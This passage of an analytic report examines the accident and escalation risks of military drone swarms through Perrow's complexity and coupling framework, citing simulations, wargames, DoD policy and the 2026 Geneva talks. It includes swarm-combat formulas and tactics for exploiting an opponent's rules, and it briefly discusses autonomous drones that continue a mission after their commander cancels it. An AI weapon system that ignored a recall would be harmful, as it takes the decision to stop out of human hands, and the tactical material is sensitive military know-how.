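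Clark and colleagues simulated a battle between 40 attackers and 40 defenders with the same speed and weapons. The attackers steered around the defenders, while the defenders flew straight at the middle of the attacking swarm. That one difference made the attackers spread out and left the defenders chasing them from behind. The attackers destroyed every defender and then the target. This advantage was not obvious to Clark and colleagues until they saw it happen.

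They then derived a formula for the number of defenders needed to stop an attack:

defenders needed ≈ 2 × *N* × (*λ*ₐ / *λ*d)⁰·⁶ × 5e^(−1.8 × *R*d / *R*ₐ)

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *λ*ₐ and *λ*d are the attackers' and defenders' rates of fire, and *R*ₐ and *R*d are the ranges of their weapons. For 50 attackers whose weapons equal the defenders', the formula gives 83 defenders. If the attackers fire twice as fast as the defenders' planners believed, it gives 125. The formula stops working when the defenders' range falls below a critical value, where the attackers are as effective as a force 10 to 100 times as large. Clark and colleagues suspect that this threshold depends on how widely the attackers steer around defenders, which is a setting in the enemy's software.

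Even a detailed simulation can overrate a defence. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, examined a common shortcut that keeps every drone in the calculation and tracks only its chance of survival. Attackers in such a model keep avoiding a defender even when it has almost certainly been destroyed. Software that searches for the best defence exploits this error by using these defenders to herd the attackers away, which Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". They replayed the plans in random trials that removed destroyed drones, and found that the shortcut had substantially overestimated the defence. Models that reduced a drone's influence along with its chance of survival, or removed the drone once that chance fell below half, matched the trials much more closely.

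The error matters for Perrow's chart because every loss changes how the remaining drones interact. Once each swarm has lost a third of its drones, a model of the two original swarms no longer describes them. Opponents may also change their tactics. *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation in Swarm to Swarm* (2022) criticises earlier models for ignoring an enemy that adapts, and cites one in which the enemy flew to a fixed destination.

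### Learning and exploiting an opponent's rules

A side that could work out its opponent's rules during an encounter would face fewer hidden interactions. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) trained software to identify which of four tactics a simulated attacking swarm was using. The tactics differed in whether the attackers divided the targets among themselves and whether they aimed ahead of moving targets. The software was right 97% of the time with 20 time steps of data, about twice as long as an attacker took to reach full speed. With large measurement errors, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

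These results depend on generous assumptions. Every attacker used the same tactic throughout, and the software had data on all their movements. Peltier and colleagues had hoped to use data from the DARPA tournament, but the tournament included only about ten engagements, complicated by breakdowns and radio trouble.

Other researchers try to recover a swarm's rules in more detail. *Learning Swarm Interaction Dynamics from Density Evolution* (2021) infers them from changes in the swarm's density in each area, without tracking individual drones. *Networking the Boids is More Robust Against Adversarial Learning* (2018) considers an observer who knows that a flock follows Reynolds's rules but has to estimate their settings.

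Observation can become part of the feedback loop. In *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2025), the defenders choose movements that make the attackers react in revealing ways. This is harmless in simulation, but in a tense encounter the other side could mistake a probing movement for the start of an attack.

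A side that knows its opponent's movement rules can also exploit them. Walton and colleagues review research on defenders that herd attackers away from a protected area, including tests with real quadcopters. Herding works only on attackers that avoid defenders. In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) simulated an opposing swarm that exploited the movement rules of a swarm guarding a perimeter. It captured between 6% and 23% of the guarding swarm without any drone having to malfunction. An opponent can also behave misleadingly while it is being observed, so that the other side learns the wrong rules.

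Predictable reactions keep a swarm on the linear side of the chart in peacetime, but an opponent can exploit them in a fight. A designer could make the swarm harder to exploit by varying its reactions at random. Its own operators would then find it harder to predict what the swarm will do and to tell a fault from a tactic.

### Surprise, unintended engagement and escalation

Warnings about opposing swarms often combine three outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness and in the evidence for them. The first is tactical surprise, in which one side's swarm gains an advantage by doing something the other side did not expect. The second is unintended engagement, in which a weapon attacks something its operators did not mean to attack. The third is escalation between states, in which governments widen or intensify a conflict.

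Tactical surprise, which need not involve an accident, has the most direct evidence, from the battle of 40 against 40 and the captured perimeter. Both were simulations, but surprise is an ordinary aim of warfare, so it needs little proof.

Unintended engagements have happened with real weapons, though the best-documented cases in this literature did not involve swarms. According to Scharre, in the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003, the battery gave a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, possibly from the way nearby radars were set up. The operator brought the battery to readiness without realising, or remembering, that it would then fire automatically. It launched a missile that hit an American F/A-18, and investigators could not establish why the missile hit the aircraft.

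Another incident in the same campaign more closely resembles two systems reacting to each other. The day after the first shoot-down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. Nobody died, and the exchange ended there. Both sides belonged to the same coalition and could sort out the mistake afterwards, which opposing swarms could not easily do. These cases make unintended engagements between swarms plausible, but they are no basis for estimating how often such engagements would occur.

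The evidence is thinnest for escalation between states. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without knowing it is crossing the other side's red line. A swarm firing because of a software fault would be accidental escalation, while a swarm following its orders into airspace the enemy considered vital would be inadvertent escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* finds historical cases of unintended escalation, but no known case of accidental war.

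Klare's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* quotes a stronger warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 named the "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between autonomous weapons as a possible cause of unintended escalation. These interactions are indeed untested, so the commission was describing a possibility. Klare's own suggestion that a swarm might override its instructions and act independently has less support. The accidents in Scharre's account happened when systems followed their rules in circumstances nobody had expected, and did not require such independence.

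Before an exchange of fire becomes a wider war, people normally have to learn what happened, decide whether the other side meant it, and choose a response. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Nobody knows whether Petrov's superiors would have retaliated if he had reported an attack, but the case shows how a human decision can interrupt a chain of events that began with a machine's error. A government would lose this chance to catch an error if it let software decide how to answer an attack on its drones.

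## Judging whether expendable drones weaken human restraint

After a clash between drones, a government can still choose how to respond, and its choice may depend on what it has lost. Some people conclude that cheap, attritable drones loosen coupling, because losing one leaves no crew to rescue, no death to avenge and no reason to fire in self-defence. Others worry that their low cost also removes reasons to hesitate before a mission, supervise it closely or call it back. Both could be right, since the first claim concerns what happens after a loss and the second mainly concerns how people behave before one.

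### What the loss of a crew sets in motion

On the night of 2 April 2026, the United States lost an F-15E fighter to enemy fire over Iran. Rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. This is tight coupling by Perrow's criteria because the rescuers could not wait, no substitute existed for those two people, and one loss exposed many other crews to danger. If a cheap drone had come down in the same place, its owner could have left it there.

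A crew may also have to defend itself in a hurry. The American F-16 pilot who destroyed a friendly Patriot radar in 2003 had seconds to decide whether the battery was about to fire. A drone's operator could have waited to find out whose radar it was, risking only the drone. In such cases, expendability gives the operator more time to decide, provided the drone's software and the operator's orders allow it to hold fire.

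The evidence on reprisals comes mostly from the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) begins with two incidents on the Turkish border. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg calls the milder response "remote-controlled restraint" and argues that when an opponent has destroyed only a machine, leaders are less angry and see less need to weaken that opponent.

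The best-known case is Iran's shootdown of an American RQ-4 Global Hawk on 20 June 2019. The drone cost about $130 million, and relations between the two countries were already tense. The World (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack.

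The case also shows the limits of this restraint. Trump called off a planned airstrike shortly before it was due, so the loss of a drone nearly led to deaths. Another president, or Trump on another day, might have let the strike go ahead.

### Seven wargames and a survey

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg ran wargames that differed only in whether the aircraft shot down had a crew. The 28 participants, all with military experience, formed seven teams, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that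 all four people aboard had died.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one participant said. Only one of the drone teams considered a military operation at the crash site, and only if it was easy.

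If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, all 35 possible sets of three teams were equally likely. Only one set matches the result, so the probability of getting it by chance was about 3%. That is suggestive, but Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical conclusions and relies more on what the participants said. The two losses also differed in price as well as in lives, since the MC-12 costs about $17 million and the Predator just over $4 million. Price probably mattered little, because the teams that lost a crew never mentioned it.

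A survey of 158 American military officers separated the effect of having a pilot aboard from the effect of the pilot's death. The officers read a similar scenario and chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot had been rescued or captured. The article shows the size of the difference only in a graph, so the survey is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its strength. Both studies questioned military people, whereas elected leaders may care more about public opinion.

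The drone teams worried that leaving the loss unanswered would invite further attacks, and they proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions or a show of force. One team planned to have fighter jets escort future drones, which would have sent pilots where Katunia had just shot down an aircraft. That team also threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again, which would have made restraint harder after a second loss.

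### From one Predator to a swarm

These studies concern single drones that cost millions of dollars, so it seems reasonable to expect even milder reactions to the loss of one cheap drone. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS, and no government could deliberate over each loss. But Ukraine is already at war, so we can't infer from its routine losses how two states in a tense peace would react.

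A swarm could also lose many drones at once. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken when repeated losses seriously reduce what a force can do, and to weaken sooner in a country with few drones. Suppose an army's only swarm has 500 drones costing $2,000 each, or $1 million in total, a quarter of the price of a Predator. If an enemy destroyed it in a minute, the army might still feel pressure to respond quickly, because it would have lost its only means of watching the border.

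The wargames and the survey tested how a state responds to losing an unarmed aircraft. The bigger gap is that they did not test how a state responds to an attack by someone else's drones. If a swarm mistakenly kills ten soldiers at a border post, the other side loses as many people as it would have if a crewed aircraft had bombed them. It may also have to decide within minutes whether more drones are coming. Expendable drones can therefore loosen coupling on the owner's side but leave it tight on the other, which greatly weakens the case for loose coupling when the two sides form one system.

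Restraint after a loss may encourage attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. The owner then loses more drones, though each loss is less likely to start a fight.

### Whether governments use drones more readily

Lin-Greenberg reviews research which found that American presidents, national security officials and the public were all more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. MIT News quotes him as saying that states in disputes are also more willing to send drones, and less likely to retaliate when they lose them. In his later book, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving states options between doing nothing and risking a crew.

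This is good evidence of greater willingness, but it doesn't measure how many missions are flown. Some added missions might also prevent fighting. One argument in the literature is that surveillance drones can deter an attack by revealing an opponent's preparations. Another is that cheap drones tempt states to restart frozen conflicts by making it easier to threaten the other side.

In October 2025, CSIS reports, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. The drones' low price made that volume possible. It is harder to tell whether it also made Russia less hesitant to attack, because Russia was already bombing those cities and may simply have used drones where it lacked missiles.

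### Supervision and recall

People still closely supervise most attack drones in Ukraine. CSIS describes a typical strike as needing a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and jamming data, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander to decide on the attack. That comes to three to six people for one small drone to hit one target. At that rate, a swarm of 100 would need 300 to 600 people, whereas one commander directed more than 100 vehicles in the DARPA exercises.

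The cheaper the drone, the larger the crew's share of a mission's cost, so an owner looking for savings will look at the crew first. Software could take over many of the crew's jobs, such as steering, without weakening restraint, but this isn't true of the commander's decision to attack. If 100 drones each find a target within ten minutes, one person approving every attack has six seconds for each. The owner can slow the swarm down, add people, or let one approval cover many attacks. An owner with expensive drones and few targets would not face this choice.

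Commanders could also be less likely to recall cheap drones. A commander who sends a crewed aircraft into worsening conditions has a strong reason to recall it, and the crew can decide to turn back on its own. A one-way attack drone may have no way to land safely. In that case, its owner saves nothing by recalling it and has no reason to stop it except concern for whoever it might hit.

Recall also requires a radio link. According to CSIS, most drones today become useless when they lose the link to their operator, so jamming can stop an attack. Onboard software removes this weakness, but a drone that can finish its mission under jamming can also finish one that its commander has tried to cancel. CSIS is inconsistent about whether fully autonomous drones are already in use. It says nobody has yet fielded drones that are autonomous from launch to strike, with Russia closest, but later says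 Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

There is little direct evidence that low cost by itself makes people supervise drones less. The argument that it does rests on incentives, and other incentives can offset them. For example, a commander who faces punishment for a mistaken attack has a reason to watch a $500 drone as carefully as an expensive one.

### The harm a swarm can do

A drone's price measures only what its owner loses when it is destroyed. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow sorted victims by their connection to the system: its operators, its other workers and users, bystanders, and future generations. Taking the crew out of an aircraft protects the operators but not people on the ground. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an unintended engagement, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, likewise does not depend on whether the weapon was expendable.

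Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, believes this harm could be large enough to put some swarms in the same class as chemical weapons. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that states should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. The drones in a fully autonomous swarm both move and choose targets by themselves. The Auterion demonstration in Maryland would not qualify, because a person picked the points to hit.

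Part of the argument is that a large enough swarm could exceed whatever number of deaths counts as "mass" destruction. Kallenborn's *Swarms of Mass Destruction* also argues that autonomous decisions are too limited, and swarms too complex, for such weapons to separate civilians from military targets effectively. It compares the potential of swarms with that of chemical weapons, biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons.

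The point about scale is weak on its own, because it applies equally to artillery shells. If half the drones in an attack get through and each of those kills two people, the attacker needs one drone for every death, so killing 10,000 people takes 10,000 drones. The attacker has to build, transport and launch all of them, whereas a single nuclear weapon can kill that many people. Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, accepts that swarms need a strong industrial base and are vulnerable to attacks on their information. Both are obstacles to a massacre, though a rich state could overcome them.

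The point about discrimination matters more. Gas harms soldiers and children alike, and releasing a swarm over a town is a similar act if the swarm cannot distinguish between them. But a swarm's ability to discriminate depends on its task. Recognizing tanks in an empty desert is much easier than recognizing armed men in a market. A commander can also limit a swarm's area and flying time, which is impossible with gas once the wind carries it. These differences in risk are a reason to classify particular uses of swarms rather than the whole category. Better recognition software would weaken Kallenborn's argument but not defeat it, because thousands of identical drones could still make the same rare mistake at once.

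Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, also sees the potential for mass destruction in autonomous weapons, and accuses armed forces and arms makers of playing it down by presenting these weapons as precise and clean. If Weber is right, that image would add to the effect of low prices and make commanders hesitate even less to approve a mission, because they would think that little could go wrong for anyone.

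How an army classifies a swarm could affect who may release it. Armies keep weapons of mass destruction under special guard and let only the highest authorities decide to use them, but they hand out cheap munitions to ordinary units. A large autonomous swarm could have the catastrophic potential of a weapon of mass destruction and still be handled as routinely as a cheap munition.

### What policy requires of human judgement

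The main American rule is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous checks of hardware and software. According to the department's summary, a weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

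The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people think it does. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the phrase means in practice that commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase in the revised version without clarifying it.

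The vagueness matters a great deal for swarms because "appropriate levels" sets no minimum number of supervisors and no limit on how many attacks one decision may cover. A commander who approves an area, a type of target and a time limit for 100 drones has exercised human judgement once. Whether that is enough depends on how well the commander could foresee what the drones would meet, and therefore on how complex the swarm is in Perrow's sense. If the Lieber Institute's reading is correct, a swarm that moves too fast for anyone to override would fail the test even if its commander had approved everything beforehand.

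On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. The department does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, though it may have issued one without publicity.

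CSIS wants the revision to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. The present definition covers a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. CSIS argues that people apply it to the drone or missile and overlook the software that assigns targets to the whole force. Its proposed definition would cover that software too. This would suit swarms well, because the decision to attack may come from several drones together or from a program on the ground, and reviewers who examine one drone at a time could miss it.

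The Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make it clear who is responsible for supervising the weapons. It could also increase the number of missions, because its purpose is to use them.

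International rules are less advanced. In November 2026, the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to review it. In its statement to the meeting, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and others opposed a specific mandate to negotiate one.

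Early on 21 November, the states agreed on a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward, while campaigners called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, since the states have agreed to start drafting but have not agreed that the text will bind them. They also lack a common definition of these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, so it is uncertain which swarms the text would cover.

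### Coupling or exposure

Hesitation before launch affects how often the owner uses a swarm, and therefore how often an accident can happen. It does not belong on Perrow's coupling axis, because it gives the swarm no extra slack once something has failed.

Suppose two armies own identical swarms with identical supervision, so both swarms belong in the same place on the chart, and each mission has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a system accident. If one army flies 10 missions a year and the other flies 1,000, the first has about a 1% chance of at least one accident in a year, and the second has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

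Restraint after a loss does bear on coupling, if the boundary of the system is wide enough to include the government and its other forces. The two effects can be combined:

retaliations per year = missions × chance of a loss per mission × chance that a loss leads to retaliation

Suppose an air force flies 20 crewed missions a year near a rival's border. Each has a 1% chance of ending in a loss, and half of all losses lead to retaliation. That gives 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1 retaliations a year, or one every ten years. The air force then switches to drones, and only 5% of losses lead to retaliation. But it now flies 200 missions a year, and the rival shoots more freely, so the chance of a loss rises to 3%. Retaliation becomes three times as frequent, at 200 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.3 a year, or about one every three years, even though each loss is a tenth as likely to provoke it. With these numbers,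 drones reduce retaliation only if the air force flies fewer than 67 missions a year.

Supervision and recall during a mission belong on the coupling axis even if the system is defined narrowly, because they determine whether someone can stop a fault before it spreads. Replacing ten supervisors with one therefore tightens the swarm's coupling. If the owner keeps all ten but flies the swarm ten times as often, the yearly risk rises without any tightening of the coupling.

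Because the drones are cheap, crews can practise often and discover faults while little is at stake, which could make the interactions more familiar and so more linear. But a long run of uneventful missions can also make crews overconfident, as it did at Docklands.

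## Placing five swarms on the chart

Perrow's chart includes aircraft, nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning, but no drones. Later writers have applied it to autonomous weapons as a class. UNIDIR's 2016 paper first suggests that "at least some" autonomous weapons would probably be complex and tightly coupled, or be part of larger systems that are. Three pages later, it extends this to autonomous weapons in general. The first claim is easier to defend. One of UNIDIR's reasons for expecting tight coupling is that many machine-learning systems consist of a single, largely opaque network, but this describes the software inside one drone rather than the connections between 20 drones.

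Horowitz and colleagues argue only that automation can tighten coupling, by taking away time, visibility and the chance for a person to intervene.

No one seems to have published a placement of drone swarms specifically on Perrow's chart. Hälterlein comes close, reporting the view that interactions within or between swarms make unpredictable events and escalation more likely, but does not use Perrow's axes. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls swarming weapons "not yet a fully mature class of technology" and recommends that definitions single them out because they raise distinct ethical, legal, technical and operational concerns. A judgment about autonomous weapons in general is a poor guide to where any one swarm belongs on the chart.

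### Counting the marks

This section places each swarm by recording which of Perrow's marks of complexity and tight coupling it has, a more transparent method than his overall judgement. Perrow lists eight marks of complexity and six of tight coupling. A shortage of substitutes is on both lists, so it counts only towards coupling here, which leaves seven marks of complexity.

The five cases are:

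- Drone show: 500 drones fly scripted paths close together. They do not adjust to one another, so they are not strictly a swarm, but they make a useful baseline.
- Five-drone strike: an operator marks five points on a target and launches all the drones with one button, as in the Maryland demonstration.
- Search swarm: ten unarmed drones spread out over a wide area and share out a lost drone's squares among themselves.
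- Cut-off strike swarm: 20 armed drones divide up targets by auction. Jamming has cut their link to the operator and blocks some of the messages between them.
- Opposing swarms: two armed swarms with rival owners react to each other.

In the next table, a question mark means the answer depends on the design or conditions. A case's lowest score counts only the "yes" entries, and its highest also counts the question marks.

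| | Drone show | Five-drone strike | Search swarm | Cut-off strike swarm | Opposing swarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts close together | yes | ? | no | ? | yes |
| Shared components | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Linked subsystems | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Feedback loops | no | no | ? | yes | yes |
| Controls that interact | ? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Indirect information | ? | ? | ? | yes | yes |
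| Poorly understood process | no | no | no | ? | yes |
| Complexity, out of 7 | 2–4 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 5–7 | 6–7 |
| Cannot wait | ? | ? | no | ? | ? |
| Fixed order | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Only one method | yes | no | no | yes | ? |
| Little slack | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Only built-in buffers | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes |
| Only built-in substitutes | yes | ? | ? | yes | yes |
| Coupling, out of 6 | 4–6 | 1–4 | 0–3 | 3–5 | 2–5 |

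By the same count, the reactor at Three Mile Island would score 7 for complexity and 5 or 6 for coupling, depending on how we count the pumps that the staff improvised during the recovery.

The following table gives the main reason for each score, and the single fact that would move each case most.

| | Complexity | Coupling | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone show | 2–4: the drones share software and fly close together, but do not respond to one another | 4–6: the paths and their order are fixed, and no drone can take another's place | How far the wind is below the drones' limit |
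| Five-drone strike | 1–3: after launch, each drone flies to its own point | 1–4: the operator has many options before launch but perhaps none afterwards | Whether the operator can call off and redirect drones in flight |
| Search swarm | 2–4: one drone's message can change another's task, but the drones keep apart | 0–3: the squares can wait, and any drone can search them | Whether the drones' messages get through |
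| Cut-off strike swarm | 5–7: the drones react to one another's silence, and nobody outside can see what they are doing | 3–5: only the methods and safeguards in the software are left | What the drones do when they lose contact |
| Opposing swarms | 6–7: each side reacts to rules it does not know | 2–5: nobody can impose a pause on both sides | Whether one side can wait without losing its drones |

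If the borders between the quadrants run through the middle of each scale, the drone show falls mostly in the dam's quadrant and the search swarm mostly in the post office's. The five-drone strike is linear but could fall on either side of the coupling border. The cut-off strike swarm and the opposing swarms are complex, and in bad conditions they fall in the same quadrant as the nuclear plant.

### The facts that decide each case

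In calm air, the drones in a show have power to spare and can hover while the pilot thinks, so their coupling score is 4. In wind above their limit, they have no spare power and can't wait, so the score rises to 6. At Docklands, the drones went from calm air to wind above their limit within minutes.

Where the five-drone strike falls on the chart depends on what the operator can still do after pressing the button. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because that person "decouples each engagement from the others". In Maryland, one press released all five drones. The operator could have prevented the whole attack, but could not have watched the first hit before deciding on the second. If the drones can break off their attack, they can wait, replace one another or try again, and the coupling score falls from 4 to 1. One mark of complexity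 is also uncertain because the test used chalk charges. With live explosives, smoke from the first hit could hide the tank from the drones behind.

A search swarm loses most of its slack if its messages stop, because neither the surviving drones nor the operator then knows which squares still need searching. *Designing for Doctrine*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, warns that a swarm whose drones depend on constant data updates is at considerable risk of failure when its command links get worse. A designer can reduce this risk by giving every drone a complete search plan before take-off. The scores cover only the search. When the drones gather around something they have found, their complexity score rises to 3–5 because they are close together.

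The cut-off strike swarm scores at least 5 for complexity whatever its drones do when they lose contact. If they hold fire, they can wait and save their weapons for later, so coupling falls to 3. If they keep attacking, coupling rises to 5.

How tightly the opposing swarms are coupled depends on the distance between them, because waiting does little harm until they are within range of each other's weapons. The military website War on the Rocks describes an imaginary battle between two forces of 500 drones. Blue's drones fly scripted formations under one operator, though each chooses a nearby enemy to attack. Red's drones adapt to one another without a central controller. Blue alone would be much more linear than Red, but in battle its operator also has to deal with Red's reactions, so Blue's simple script does little to make the combined system linear.

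Counting is crude because it gives every mark the same weight, and a feedback loop between armed swarms surely matters more than how close together the drones in a show fly. The scores are therefore better for comparing swarms than for estimating how often they will have accidents. They also don't measure harm, so the show can score higher for coupling than any of the armed swarms, although its drones carry only lights.

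### Design changes that move a swarm

Perrow illustrates the drawback of safer designs with Canadian reactors, which are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Dulac and colleagues think he was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which can itself cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer measures that simplify or decouple a system. Their criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, whose encyclopedia entry also recommends decoupling, but distinguishing such measures from redundancy is useful because some safety measures remove connections between drones and others add them.

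Time and area limits remove opportunities for error. Scharre compares two missiles that home in on enemy radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so its operator has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same software fault made both missiles mistake civilian equipment for radars, the Harpy would be far more likely to find some and attack it. Similar limits on a swarm mainly reduce the harm it can do, but they also reduce complexity a little because designers have fewer situations to test. However, the swarm misses targets that appear late or leave the area. The limits can also conflict with other rules. A drone near the boundary may be able to avoid hitting a neighbour only by leaving the area, and if every drone's time runs out at once, they will all crowd the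 same route home.

A swarm can also isolate faulty drones, so that the others stop responding to them. This cuts the feedback that let a stuck robot hold back its neighbours, but it requires a reliable test for faults. Suppose two drones in a swarm of 100 are faulty, and the test catches 90% of faulty drones but also flags 5% of healthy ones. On average, the swarm isolates 1.8 faulty drones and 4.9 healthy ones, so nearly three-quarters of the isolated drones are healthy. The owner loses their work, and the other drones still have to avoid them. A gust that made every drone fly oddly could lead them all to isolate one another, breaking up the swarm although no drone had failed.

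Dividing a swarm into smaller independent groups works like dividing airspace into sectors. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control partly to its separate sectors, which interact only through carefully controlled handovers. Splitting 100 drones into ten separate groups of ten cuts the number of pairs that could affect each other from 4,950 to 450, but the groups can no longer share spares. If a mission needs 80 of the 100 drones and each has a 5% chance of failing, a single swarm will almost never fall short. If each group of ten needs eight of its own drones, the chance that at least one group falls short is about 11%. Commanders could let groups lend drones to one another, but every loan would restore some of the connections that the division removed. Two groups might also attack the same target near their border, or each leave it to the other.

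Mixed software, like a mixed fleet, can loosen coupling but adds complexity. Testers have one pairing to examine with a single program and 15 with five programs, including each program with itself. The owner also has to maintain all five and train crews to recognise how each behaves. In the count of marks, operators' poorer understanding of the process could cancel out the benefit of removing a shared component.

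A safe default on lost contact would do most for the cut-off strike swarm. Scharre distinguishes three policies:

- Fail-safe: the drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and does not use lethal force to defend itself.
- Fail-dangerous: the drone attacks only approved targets but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- Fail-deadly: the drone may find and attack new targets.

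Even the fail-safe policy lets a drone that has lost contact attack an approved target after circumstances have changed. If an ambulance stops beside the target, nobody can call the drone off. A stricter default would make it abandon every attack when it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop the whole swarm by jamming it. Jamming only some of the drones adds another interaction, because those that lose contact turn away while the rest continue the attack through the same airspace.

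### Checking a placing with hazard analysis

Counting marks can miss connections that the analyst did not think to look for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a systematic way to look for them. *System safety engineering*, a 2014 blog post about Leveson's work, explains that she regards safety as a property of a whole system rather than its components. An analyst using STPA asks how people or software could lose proper control of the system, even if no part breaks. The post proposes applying STPA to swarms of self-driving vehicles.

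Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied a version that concentrates on coordination. They work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and studied a five-day course for operators of Valkyrie, a system with three types of drone. The trainees took turns in two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and monitored the results, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. They managed up to three drones. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings, and analysed them in four steps:

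1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be a crashed drone, and a hazard might be a drone that stays out with too little battery.
2. Map who controls whom and what information they receive. The map for Valkyrie included both operators, the drones, the instructor and the software that takes over in an emergency.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, such as an order that comes too late. The researchers checked nine elements of coordination, among them authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.
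4. Work out how each unsafe action could lead to a loss, and turn the answer into requirements for the design or the training.

One hazard was that operators sometimes misjudged whether a colleague was giving an order or speaking as an equal, particularly when switching roles, and this delayed tasks. For example, a vehicle operator might notice that a drone's battery is low and ask for the drone back. If the mission operator takes this as a suggestion, the drone may keep searching until it can no longer reach home, even though every component works. Stensrud and colleagues recommended that the display show who has authority over each task, and that operators train with realistic scenarios.

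This finding could change where the five-drone strike is placed. If two people who swapped roles ran the strike, its entry for "controls that interact" would change from no to yes, and its complexity would rise from 1–3 to 2–4. Another finding could raise the lower figure to 3. When Valkyrie's drones lost contact or ran low on power, their emergency software worked reliably, but the operators were unsure whether the drones would continue their tasks. An analyst who looked only at the software would have recorded a success. The operators had to infer what the drones were doing, which is one of Perrow's marks of complexity.

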